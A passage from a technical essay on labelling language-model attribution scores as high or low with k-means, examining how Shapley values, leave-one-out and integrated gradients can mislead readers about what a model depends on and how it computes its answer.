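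Suppose five sentences score 3.0, 2.5, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.0, in that order. The third and fifth are dropped because they score below 1.5. The first two are neighbours, so they become one passage with a score of 3.0, and the fourth stays separate with 1.8. The softmax gives these two passages shares of 0.77 and 0.23. The first passage's share is above 0.7, so the fourth sentence goes uncited even though it passed the first step. When two passages remain, the lower-scoring one is dropped if its score is more than about 0.85 below the other's.

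If every sentence scores below 1.5, the statement gets no citation. Chuang and colleagues allowed this but wanted to limit such cases in the training data, so they discarded any answer in which more than 30% of the statements had no citation, leaving about 11,000 examples. A model trained on these had an average citation score of 65.7, compared with 73.8 for a model trained on an existing citation dataset. Those scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't show whether 1.5, 0.7 and four were good choices.

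*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) also combines two cut-offs. The first sets how much a document must contribute to a token for the contribution to count as high. The second sets the percentage of a statement's tokens that must receive a high contribution before the document is cited for that statement, which prevents one unusual token from producing a citation.

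*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two cut-off rules. Its system describes groups of neurons in a language model. It computes how much each input token contributes to a group's activity, highlights the tokens above a cut-off, and has one language model describe what the highlighted tokens have in common. A second model then predicts the contribution scores from the description alone. The closer its predictions are to the real scores, the better the description.

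One rule chose the cut-off from a list of percentiles, taking the highest that still highlighted at least n different pieces of text. The other set the cut-off at the n-th highest score in the whole dataset. Both were tested with n set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The percentile rule with n = 1 gave the best descriptions. Generating 20 candidate descriptions instead of five, and keeping the best, also improved the results substantially.

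This evidence is useful for describing what activates a group of neurons. It doesn't show that the percentile rule finds the tokens that matter most to the model's answer, because the test measures how well descriptions predict the attribution scores. *ADAG* didn't include k-means as a cut-off rule either, although it used k-means as the last step in grouping the neurons.

Trinh and colleagues tested the above-uniform rule on passages whose correct labels were known. They trained models on one collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from texts the models had not been trained on. For two of the four attribution methods, a passage with at least one sixth of the total score counted as new information, and the others counted as already known.

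No method did much better than guessing. The highest accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for random labels. The problem was probably the scores, which k-means would also have used, rather than the choice of cut-off. A measure of how well the scores separated the two kinds of passage across all possible cut-offs was also close to 0.5. No single cut-off for the whole dataset would have worked, because the scores contained almost no information about where the knowledge came from.

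### What k-means adds and what it lacks

K-means is most useful when there are no human annotations and no good reason to expect a particular number of important tokens. Unlike top-n selection, it can label one token high in one prompt and five in the next. It also doesn't need a preset percentage or minimum score, and the usual ways of rescaling a prompt's scores don't change its labels. The same settings therefore work for attribution methods with very different units.

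But k-means adapts to the gaps between scores, which may not match what the model depends on. When a slightly higher score for "superb" moves "slow" to the low cluster, k-means doesn't test whether the output would change more with "slow" included, because it never runs the model. Chrysostomou and Aletras's method does test this, but it needs one extra run of the model for each number of tokens it tries.

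K-means also always labels at least one token high, unless all the scores are equal. Several of the other rules share this weakness. In "It starts at nine", where the largest score is 0.03, the above-uniform rule labels "nine" high and the 90% rule labels all four words high. Top-n selection always picks n tokens. Only a rule whose minimum score is set independently of the prompt, such as a fixed cut-off or the first step of *SelfCite*'s conversion, can reliably select no tokens when all the scores are tiny.

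Some researchers deliberately rule out an empty set. *Learning to Explain* uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for its scores, but labels the highest-scoring token important if none reaches 0.5, on the grounds that every prediction has at least some supporting evidence. That may be true, but the evidence could be spread over many tokens with small scores, and highlighting only one of them would then be misleading.

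We can give k-means this option simply by adding a minimum score. With leave-one-out scores for a probability, we might require a token to change the probability by at least 0.1 before calling it high. "It starts at nine" would then have no high words, and "slow" and "superb" would stay high in the film review. We have to apply the minimum after clustering, because removing words first can change the clusters. If we discard every word in the film review that scores below 0.1 and run k-means on the remaining five, only "superb" is in the high cluster.

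## What do "high" and "low" say about the model's behaviour?

A high label means that a token's score, from one attribution method and for one output, is closer to the higher cluster mean than to the lower one. The label describes only how that score compares with the others in the list. People usually want to know something about the model, so they read more into the labels.

Readers may interpret the labels in three ways, all of which can be wrong even when the scores are exact. They may assume that the high tokens are necessary, so the output would change a lot without them. They may assume that the high tokens are sufficient, so the model would produce much the same output from those tokens alone. Or they may assume that they can ignore the low tokens. Removing all the low tokens at once tests whether the high ones are sufficient, but people often apply this third assumption to one token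 at a time and expect that changing a low word won't matter.

### Tokens that can replace each other

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, a, b and c. The output is 1 if a or b is present, and c adds 0.1. With all three tokens the output is 1.1.

| Tokens removed | Output | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.1 | 0 |
| b | 1.1 | 0 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| a and b | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The first three rows give the leave-one-out scores, which are 0, 0 and 0.1. K-means puts c alone in the high cluster, and this split fits the scores perfectly, since $W$ is zero. But removing c lowers the output by only 0.1, and keeping only c reduces it from 1.1 to 0.1. Removing both low tokens lowers the output by 1.0, although removing either one alone has no effect.

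This is redundancy, as in the earlier example of two sentences that both give the date of a battle. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that redundancy also makes tests that remove features one after another misleading, because whichever of the two tokens is removed first looks useless.

Shapley values reverse the labels. In half of the possible orders a comes before b and adds 1, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its score is 0.5. The score of b is also 0.5, and c still scores 0.1, so a and b are now high. Removing both lowers the output by 1.0, and keeping only these two preserves 1.0 of it. The high cluster is therefore close to necessary and sufficient as a group, although neither token is necessary by itself.

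Shapley values don't always solve the problem, because they divide the credit among the copies. If eleven tokens were interchangeable in the way a and b are, each would score 1/11, or about 0.091, and c, at 0.1, would again be the only high token. A long document that keeps repeating its main fact could produce labels like these.

### Tokens that need each other

If the rule is changed so that the output is 1 only if a and b are both present, with c still adding 0.1, the Shapley values are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Now a adds 1 when it arrives after b, which again happens in half of the orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a similar example, in which a model multiplies two inputs that are both 1 and each gets a Shapley value of 0.5.

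The labels are the same under both rules, even though the model behaves differently. Under the "or" rule, a is sufficient but not necessary for the main part of the output, while under the "and" rule it is necessary but not sufficient.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a quantity that separates the two cases, the Harsanyi dividend. It is what a group of tokens adds beyond the contributions of the smaller groups inside it. If $v$ is the output from a set of tokens, and no tokens give an output of 0, the dividend of the pair is:

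$$d(a,b) = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b)$$

The pair's dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 under the "or" rule, because the second token repeats what the first supplied. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 under the "and" rule, because the whole effect comes from the combination. A Shapley value gives each token an equal share of the dividend of every group it belongs to. Token a therefore scores 1 − ½ = ½ under the "or" rule and 0 + ½ = ½ under the "and" rule, so two different situations produce the same score.

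Leave-one-out adds the full dividend to each token's score instead of splitting it among them, so token a scores 1 − 1 = 0 under one rule and 0 + 1 = 1 under the other. Measuring what a token does on its own leaves the dividend out.

| Token and rule | Added alone | Removed from the full prompt | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, "or" rule | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a, "and" rule | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c, either rule | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

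The three numbers match for c because it doesn't interact with the other tokens. When the numbers differ for a token, a single label can't describe what that token does.

The labels also depend on the baseline, even when the model and the input stay the same. In the multiplication example, integrated gradients give each input a score of ½ if both start at 0. If the first input starts at 1 instead, the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input changes on the way to the real values. K-means can't separate the two equal scores, but with scores of 0 and 1 it labels the first input low and the second high.

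### Are the highest-scoring features sufficient?

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, tested whether the features that SHAP ranks highest are enough to produce a prediction. They used one classifier for credit applications and one for spam emails. For each input, they copied SHAP's top n features, with n from 1 to 9, into other examples from the data and estimated how often the model then gave the original prediction. They compared this with the result for the best set of n features found by their own method, LENS, which searches through the possible sets.

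LENS found sets that were more sufficient than SHAP's top features at every size, on both datasets. The comparison favours LENS, because LENS searches for what the test measures. Even so, the result shows that SHAP's top features were not the most sufficient sets.

The example with a, b and c shows how this can happen. Under the "or" rule, a and b have the two highest Shapley values and together produce an output of 1.0. But a and c produce 1.1, because b adds nothing once a is present. Watson and colleagues prove that a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature increases the sufficiency of a random set of other features, so the features with the highest values don't necessarily form the best set.

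They also trained a small neural network to classify film reviews and gave it the shortened sentence "read book forget movie", which it wrongly classified as positive. The prediction followed the "and" rule, since the words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for it and replacing any one of them with "plate" made it negative.

Their other sentence, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", was harder to summarise. The model correctly classified it as negative, and either "choose" or "even" alone was sufficient for that prediction. Replacing "better" or "paul" flipped the prediction, although neither was sufficient alone. Someone who saw all four words labelled high would not know that they affected the prediction in different ways.

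*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that there is no standard way to turn a Shapley value into a statement about what a model will do, so developers rely on their own idea of what the value represents. Replacing the values with two labels makes this easier, because "high" already sounds like a statement about the model's behaviour.

### When an irrelevant feature scores higher

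*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a more serious criticism, that Shapley values can rank a feature that makes no difference to a prediction above one that determines it. The paper considers sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take, and includes only sets in which every feature is needed for that guarantee. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

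Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features above two or three, irrelevant features can have nonzero scores, although one would expect them to score zero. They construct yes-or-no classifiers in which irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones, and others in which a relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

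| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

We want to explain the output when both inputs are 1. The first input guarantees an output of 1 whatever the second is, so only the first is relevant.

To compute the Shapley values, we treat an absent input as unknown and average the output over its possible values. The average is 0.75 if we know neither input, 1 if we know only the first, 1.25 if we know only the second, and 1 if we know both. Learning the first input changes the average by +0.25 if we learn it before the second and by −0.25 if we learn it after, so its Shapley value is the mean of these, 0. Learning the second input changes the average by +0.50 if we learn it before the first and by 0 if we learn it after, so its Shapley value is 0.25. K-means therefore labels the second input high and the first low, even though the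 first is decisive and the second is irrelevant.

Leave-one-out gets this case right: switching the second input to 0 changes nothing, while switching the first changes the output by 0.5. But leave-one-out failed with redundant tokens, where Shapley values helped, so neither method is safer in general.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, checked how often an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in less artificial classifiers. It happened for 19.7% of the inputs to a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis and about 17% of the inputs to another tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For five classifiers they built from public datasets, the figure ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The figures for the two trees count every possible combination of feature values, so they may not match how often the problem occurs in practice.

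The paper lists all the Shapley values for one input to the meningitis tree. Two sets of features guarantee the prediction: the patient's age with the absence of vomiting, or age with the area where the patient lives. Age scores 0.357, and vomiting and area score 0.045 each. Petechiae, small spots on the skin, are irrelevant for this patient but score −0.143, about three times the score of vomiting or area in absolute terms.

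K-means on the absolute values labels only age high. Age is necessary for the prediction, but it is not sufficient without vomiting or area, which are both labelled low. Vomiting and area are redundant in the same way as a and b, so we can ignore either one but not both. Selecting the top two features instead would add petechiae, but age and petechiae together would still not guarantee the prediction.

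### How defenders of Shapley values respond

Huang and Marques-Silva also list objections to their argument, some of which readers had raised about their earlier reports, and answer them.

Two other definitions of Shapley values also give labels that are the wrong way round for the two-input model, although a common objection is that the criticism depends on one definition. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues that SHAP's stated way of handling absent features is conceptually wrong, and that these features should keep their usual distribution whatever the known features are. In the two-input model the inputs are independent, so both definitions give the same averages. With a baseline of 0 for absent inputs, the first input scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, so the labels are still the wrong way round. Huang and Marques-Silva report that baselines made the problem more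 frequent in their initial experiments.

Another objection is that the counterexamples are small and contrived. The reply is that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and that the decision trees show the problem also occurs in practical classifiers. This evidence refutes the claim that Shapley values always identify the relevant features, but it doesn't show how often they go wrong in a large language model.

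Defenders of Shapley values also say that these values and relevance measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that people have justified Shapley values by saying that a feature with no influence scores 0, and that their examples contradict this claim if "influence" has its ordinary meaning.

In the two-input model, learning the second input changes the average output when the first is unknown, and the Shapley value measures that change correctly. But a user who sees "high" next to the second input will probably think, wrongly, that it mattered to this prediction.

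SHAP's wide use is weak evidence that its scores are reliable, because a misleading score usually looks like a good one and few users can check. Létoffé and colleagues argue that popularity can't establish rigour. They are replying to recent work that defends SHAP by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and its more than 34,000 citations.

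In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the characteristic function, which assigns a value to each set of features, rather than Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adds that replacing Shapley values with other measures can also give unsatisfactory results. In their 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues use a characteristic function that gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The first input of the two-input model then correctly scores 1 and the second scores 0.

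They compared the corrected scores with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of how much two rankings overlap at the top, where 1 is a perfect match. With absolute SHAP scores, the average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.69 on another small dataset, and close to zero on images of handwritten digits. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation.

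Correcting the scores doesn't make the two labels reliable, however. For the patient in the meningitis example, the corrected scores would be 2/3 for age, 1/6 each for vomiting and area, and 0 for everything else. These scores separate relevant from irrelevant features perfectly, but k-means still puts age alone in the high cluster, and vomiting and area in the low cluster with six irrelevant features.

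*Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies similar scores for database queries, notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. Therefore, no score that is quick to compute can be guaranteed to reflect relevance in every case.

The definition may be too strict to be useful for text. Keeping "superb" in the film review doesn't guarantee a positive prediction, because the other eight words could change to damning ones. A set of tokens that guarantees a language model's prediction whatever the other tokens are might have to include most of the prompt, which would make nearly every token relevant. So the critics' percentages don't apply to prompts, but their examples still show that a correctly computed score can produce a misleading label.

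### Planted features

We rarely know which features a trained model uses, which makes it hard to check the scores. To get around this, Zhou and colleagues took photos of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photos could predict them. They then altered every photo with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or changing its brightness. A model could predict the new labels well only by using the alteration.

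They trained 100 models this way, and 70% of them reached a test accuracy above 95%. For those models, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered area. None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the total absolute score in the altered area, and the rest went to parts of the photo that couldn't have helped the model. The altered area covered 40% of the image on average, so scores scattered at random would have put about 40% there.

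These were image models, and the exact percentages may differ for text. But the results show that a feature can get a high score even when the model had no reason to use it, and here the cause can't be redundancy between the planted feature and something else in the photo. Changing the cut-off between high and low can't fully correct such scores.

Their design also allows for a model relying on the absence of a feature, which token labels leave out. If only positive photos have a watermark, a model can call a photo negative because the watermark is missing. In the same way, a model might call a review negative partly because it contains no praise, but the missing praise has no token to label high.

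### A price that scored almost zero

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on low labels in language models. Researchers increasingly use these models as stand-ins for human customers. Mohammadi asked the models to choose between products and measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the choice.

In the main example, flight A is a five-hour trip for $200, while flight B takes only two hours but costs $350. The model has to reply with just "A" or "B". The output is the log-odds of "A" against "B", so positive scores favour flight A. Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 pieces, mostly single words, and replaced absent words with underscores. The Shapley values are averages over 1,000 random orders. These are the results for the prices and travel times with Meta's model Muse Glimmer:

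| Piece | Shapley value | Added alone | Removed from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| 5 hours | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| $350 | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| 2 hours | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |

The price of flight B has a Shapley value of almost zero, but removing it from the full prompt lowers the log-odds of flight A by 1.50. The model gives flight A a probability of 0.438 with the full prompt, so without "$350" the probability would be about 0.15. The two measures also differ in sign, since the Shapley value points very slightly towards flight B, while B's high price in the full prompt moves the model towards flight A.

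K-means on the absolute values would label "$350" low. The four pieces in the table hold 11.2% of the total absolute score, so the average across all 49 pieces is about 0.14. The cut-off is halfway between the two cluster means. The higher mean is above the average and the lower one can't be negative, so any score below half the average is labelled low. The score with the largest absolute value, −1.30, belongs to the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with A or B.

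The two measures disagree because a Shapley value averages over many incomplete prompts. In a prompt that is mostly underscores, a lone "$350" has little effect on the model's output. It has more effect when the other price and the surrounding words are present, as they are in the prompt the researcher wrote.

A low share of the credit also didn't mean the model ignored the prices and times. For Muse Glimmer, these four pieces accounted for a median of 8.6% of the total absolute score across 16 versions of the flight question. In ten of those versions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, and the model chose that flight in all ten with a probability above 0.9.

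Mohammadi distinguishes two reasons for a Shapley value near zero. A piece may have little effect whatever else is in the prompt, or it may push the answer in different directions depending on the other words, so that the effects cancel. Adding "only" before "$200" is an example of the second. In the original wording, it raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Across 1,024 equivalent wordings of the question, it raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The average effect was −0.01 log-odds, and the Shapley value was 0.03.

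Another low-scoring piece, the sentence "You are a consumer", had an even larger effect in a different model, Gemma 4 12B. Adding it before the question lowered the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, although it received only about 1% of the total absolute score. It seems to have worked mainly by changing how the model responded to the rest of the prompt, since the share of the prices and times rose from 21% to 34%.

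For these reasons, Mohammadi reports three numbers for each piece: its Shapley value, its effect when added alone, and its effect when removed from the full prompt. Anyone who wants to treat low tokens as safe to change should check the effect of removing each one, and also of removing them together, in case some are redundant with each other.

*Null importance* (2026) notes that the meaning of a score of exactly zero depends on the quantity that the Shapley values divide up, such as a model's output or its prediction error. The paper also points out that a feature adding nothing when all the others are available can still get a nonzero score, because it helps smaller sets that lack a substitute for it. So Shapley values can produce a high label for a token whose removal changes nothing, as well as a low label for one whose removal changes a lot.

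### What the cut-off does to the formal properties

People often choose Shapley values or integrated gradients because the scores have proven mathematical properties. The labels don't inherit most of them.

*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) describes a misleading cut-off in ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new image with examples from its training data. To show which part of an image matches, ProtoPNet computes a map of scores and crops the image around those above the 95th percentile. The paper points out that this cut-off violates sensitivity, which requires a feature to have a non-zero score if changing it changes the output. The crop hides some features with non-zero scores, so they look as though they had no effect.

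The same happens with k-means if we treat low as zero. In the film review, "ending" scores 0.20 and is labelled low, so anyone who sees only the highlighted words would conclude that it contributed nothing.

The high words also don't completely account for the model's behaviour. If the film review's signed scores are Shapley values, they add up to 0.97, the total change in the probability of "positive". The two high words contribute 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 of this. The seven low words contribute the other 0.52, more than half, although none of them scores above 0.20.

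Linearity is another property that Shapley values and integrated gradients share. If we add two outputs together, each token's scores add up as well. This is what lets us explain a whole answer by summing the scores for its tokens' log-probabilities. Labels don't work this way, as these invented scores for a three-token answer show:

| Input token | First answer token | Second answer token | Third answer token | Whole answer |
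|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| r | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For each of the three answer tokens, k-means labels as high only the input token that scores 1.0, so q is low every time. But for the whole answer, q is the only high token. We therefore can't find the important tokens for an answer by counting how often each one was labelled high. We have to add up each token's scores first, then split the totals with k-means.

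Some of the properties still hold after clustering. Exact k-means always gives tokens with equal scores the same label, and when it clusters absolute values, it never labels a token that scores zero as high. But even the full set of properties wouldn't justify the stronger interpretations of the labels. Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its method satisfies all of them, and they note that Shapley values do. Yet in the two-input model, the Shapley values give the higher score to the input that made no difference to the prediction.

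## Can the labels be read as an account of the model's reasoning?

An attribution score measures how much the output depends on a token. The model's reasoning is the computation that turns the tokens into the output, such as comparing two opinions or adding two numbers. The labels don't show which computation the model used. In the film review, "slow" and "superb" could both be labelled high whether the model weighed the complaint against the praise or added up a stored rating for each word. A model that only adds ratings would give the same output for "The film was superb but the ending was slow", which is a different opinion.

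### Two programs with the same labels

Suppose two simple programs answer the question "There are 2 rows of 2 chairs. How many chairs?" Both ignore everything except the two numbers. One program adds them and the other multiplies them. If a missing number counts as 0, these are the results:

| | Adding program | Multiplying program |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each 2 | 2 | 2 |
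| Integrated gradient of each 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out score of each 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer for 3 rows of 5 chairs | 8 | 15 |

Every other word scores 0, so k-means puts the two numbers in the high cluster for both programs and all three methods. These labels are correct, since both answers depend on both numbers and nothing else. But they don't show that adding is the wrong operation for the question. The leave-one-out scores are twice as large for the multiplying program, but multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the k-means clusters.

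The same computation can also produce different labels. If the adding program reads "2 rows of 9 chairs", it treats both numbers the same way, but they score 2 and 9, and only the 9 is labeled high.

Trying more prompts would soon show whether a model is adding or multiplying, but it wouldn't distinguish two programs that always give the same answer, such as one that looks up products in a stored table and one that multiplies by repeated addition. Leave-one-out removal and Shapley values use only a model's outputs, so they give these two programs identical scores on every prompt, and we can tell the programs apart only by looking inside them.

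Sometimes we only need to know what the model depends on. If a model that screens job applications depends on the applicant's name, that is a problem whatever it does with the name. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) defends attribution on similar grounds, since some users just want to know which part of the prompt the model relied on. The paper then tests whether attribution can find that part when the model has to work out a rule.

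### Finding the example that settles the rule

Ye and colleagues gave language models prompts made of worked examples, most of which fitted two rules. For instance, turning "a a" into "a a a a" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. One example in each prompt showed which rule was right, such as turning "t t t" into "t t t t t", which fits only the first rule. A good attribution method should give this example a high score, because the prompt doesn't determine the right rule without it.

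The study covered six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The researchers trained the models on each task, wrote 360 questions per task, and analysed only the questions that a model answered correctly. They added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the key example had the highest total. With ten examples in the prompt, a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

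Removing one example at a time generally worked best, which is unsurprising because the researchers designed the tasks to be unsolvable without the key example. Yet it often failed. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, along with the model's accuracy when the researchers left out the key example:

| The two possible rules | Accuracy without the key example, if the first rule is right | If the second rule is right | Key example ranked first |
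|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply their number | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Check the verb, or the type of noun | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Check for a verb ending in "-ing", or for "The" at the start | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Check for an adjective, or for title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In three of the five tasks, the model nearly always followed the first rule when it didn't have the key example. Each rule was right for half of the questions, so the model would have answered about half of them correctly anyway, and removing the key example made little difference there. That matches the success rates of 50% to 56%.

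Default rules can't be the whole explanation, though. The model's preference was about equally weak in the second and last tasks, but removing examples identified the key one 92% of the time in one task and 51% in the other.

A default rule is part of the model's computation, but it isn't in the prompt, so no token's score can represent it. A reader who sees the key example labelled low might think that the model misunderstood the task, when it had applied the right rule from the start.

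The other methods were less reliable. Integrated gradients were the least accurate of the three gradient-based methods on all five tasks and on a sixth that only required recalling a value from the prompt. The simplest method, the size of the gradient, usually did better. Ye and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients do poorly because the prompts along the path from a blank baseline to a prompt full of examples may no longer describe the same task. Gradient-based methods also tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better on larger models, but worse when the prompt contained more examples.

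These tasks are artificial, and the study didn't test Shapley values. But artificial tasks are the favourable case, because the researchers knew which example mattered and could check the results against it, which nobody could have done with an ordinary prompt.

### Mathematics mistakes that the scores didn't explain

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes made by Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters on four standard benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (multi-step tasks using software tools), EvalPlus (writing code) and MATH. For each mistake, they found the first wrong token and a better alternative, then used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to explain why the model scored the wrong one higher. This method passes the output's score back through the model one layer at a time.

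They kept a mistake only if swapping in the better token corrected it. Between 17% and 41% of the mistakes on each benchmark passed this and the other filters, so the results describe only mistakes that depend on a single token.

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the scores of the input tokens were enough to explain most of the mistakes. In one prompt, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the smallest model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the prompt had not counted against writing one, while in a larger model it clearly did.

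On MATH, a substantial fraction of the mistakes remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. In one example, a model approximated 1.0175 to the power of 20 by writing "1.4" and then a 0, when the next digit should have been a 1. An attribution method might correctly give high scores to 1.0175 and 20, but the mistake lies in how the model calculated the power. Tan and colleagues think explaining it may require tracing individual neurons.

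The scores did find tokens that the mistakes depended on. In a test on 60 mistakes from all four benchmarks, the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time, and took an average of only 1.7 tokens. So attribution can succeed at finding dependence and still leave the computation unexplained. (The test didn't require the model to switch to the right token, and masking a number in a calculation could easily replace one wrong digit with another.)

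In another example, the model should have begun its answer with a pair of angle brackets, but it wrote "First", a word from the instructions. The input scores showed "First" pushing towards the mistake, and the brackets and the word "brackets" pushing strongly against it. These scores don't explain why "First" was more likely than the brackets, by odds of about 190 to 1. Tracing the scores through the layers showed that the brackets were slightly ahead in layer 16, and that "First" then gained more in the later layers. This is closer to an account of the computation, although it doesn't explain why "First" gained more in those layers.

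In one of the MATH mistakes, the preference for the wrong token came mostly from the start-of-text token and other built-in biases, and very little came from the reasoning in the prompt. Removing the start-of-text token before clustering, as people usually do, would leave only tokens that hardly mattered.

Tan and colleagues also used k-means to look for types of mistake. They took the 23 mistakes that the input scores hadn't explained, recorded how the score built up from layer to layer in each, and found clusters of 13, 7 and 3. When they clustered the same mistakes by where the score came from instead, the two groupings agreed no better than chance. They warn that the clusters only describe the data and aren't evidence of distinct types of failure.

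### How people read the highlights

Tan and colleagues had two annotators look at the highlighted text and independently judge whether each mistake was explained by the input scores, explained only by tracing the layers, or unexplained. The annotators at first agreed on 71% of the IFEval mistakes, 50% of the MATH mistakes and 47% of the EvalPlus mistakes.

They also had to say whether the model had erred by giving too little weight to a relevant token, too much to an irrelevant one, or both. Agreement on this ranged from 39% to 58%. Each figure is based on only 5 to 21 mistakes, but if the highlights alone had explained the mistakes, two trained readers should have agreed more often.

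After the annotators discussed the category definitions, their agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% for the first question and 83% for the second. People can therefore learn to read highlights consistently, but readers who follow the same rules can also make the same mistakes.

Readers supply part of the explanation themselves. The highlights showed that "commas" had little influence, but the annotators could conclude that it had too little only because they already knew the word should have mattered. That inference is reasonable when the instruction is as clear as "no commas". It is riskier when readers are guessing how the model approached a problem, because people naturally imagine how they would have used the highlighted words themselves, for example by multiplying when they see "2 rows of 2 chairs".

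The annotators saw graded highlights, red for tokens that supported the mistake and blue for tokens that opposed it. Two labels based on absolute scores would have hidden this direction. "First" and the angle brackets could both have been labelled high, and a reader might have thought the brackets contributed to the mistake when they opposed it. Grading and colour prevent that misreading, but they wouldn't help with the chairs, because the two programs have identical Shapley values.

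### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often in thousands of tokens. We can read this reasoning instead of guessing it from the labels, but writing it out also makes the labels on the prompt less reliable.

A model that writes text one token at a time takes everything it has written so far as input for the next token. Once it has written "so Y is 7", it can copy the 7 into its answer without using the prompt again. Attribution methods then give most of the score to the written reasoning, even though the 7 came from the prompt.

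Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, tested Qwen3-8B on a task that requires following a value through a chain of variables. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning, but the prompt received 19% of the total score without it and 7% with it.

They also measured what fraction of the tokens known to matter were among the top 10% of prompt tokens by score, and it fell from 26% to 9%. A random ranking would average about 10%, so with written reasoning the scores were no better than chance at finding the important part of the prompt. Both comparisons come from a single example, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is.

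The two results have different consequences for a high and low split. Here is an invented example in which each statement counts as one unit and the scores are shares of the total:

| | Direct answer | Reasoning takes score evenly | Reasoning takes score unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X = 7" | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| "Y = X" | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.01 |
| "Z = 3" | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| "What is Y?" | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.07 |
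| Written reasoning | none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| High if we cluster everything | "X = 7", "Y = X" | written reasoning | written reasoning |
| High if we cluster only the prompt | "X = 7", "Y = X" | "X = 7", "Y = X" | "What is Y?" |

If we cluster all the tokens together, the high cluster contains only the reasoning and the whole prompt is in the low cluster. The prompt still mattered despite its low label, since the model couldn't have written the reasoning without it.

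If we cluster only the prompt, a smaller total does no harm (middle column) unless the reasoning takes more of the score from some tokens than from others (last column). The drop from 26% to 9% suggests that the loss was uneven in Pan and colleagues' example, because they had already left the model's own text out of the ranking.

The labels don't show how little of the total score the prompt received. When Pan and colleagues compared other attribution methods, they also removed this information by discarding the scores of the generated text and rescaling the prompt scores to add up to 1. That is a sensible way to compare rankings, but anyone who splits the prompt tokens of a reasoning model should report the prompt's share of the total score before rescaling.

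Pan and colleagues' own method, FlashTrace, tries to return the score to the prompt. It first attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning. Then it attributes the reasoning to the prompt, giving more weight to the parts of the reasoning that scored highly in the first pass. With one extra pass, the final score of a prompt token is:

$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)}$$

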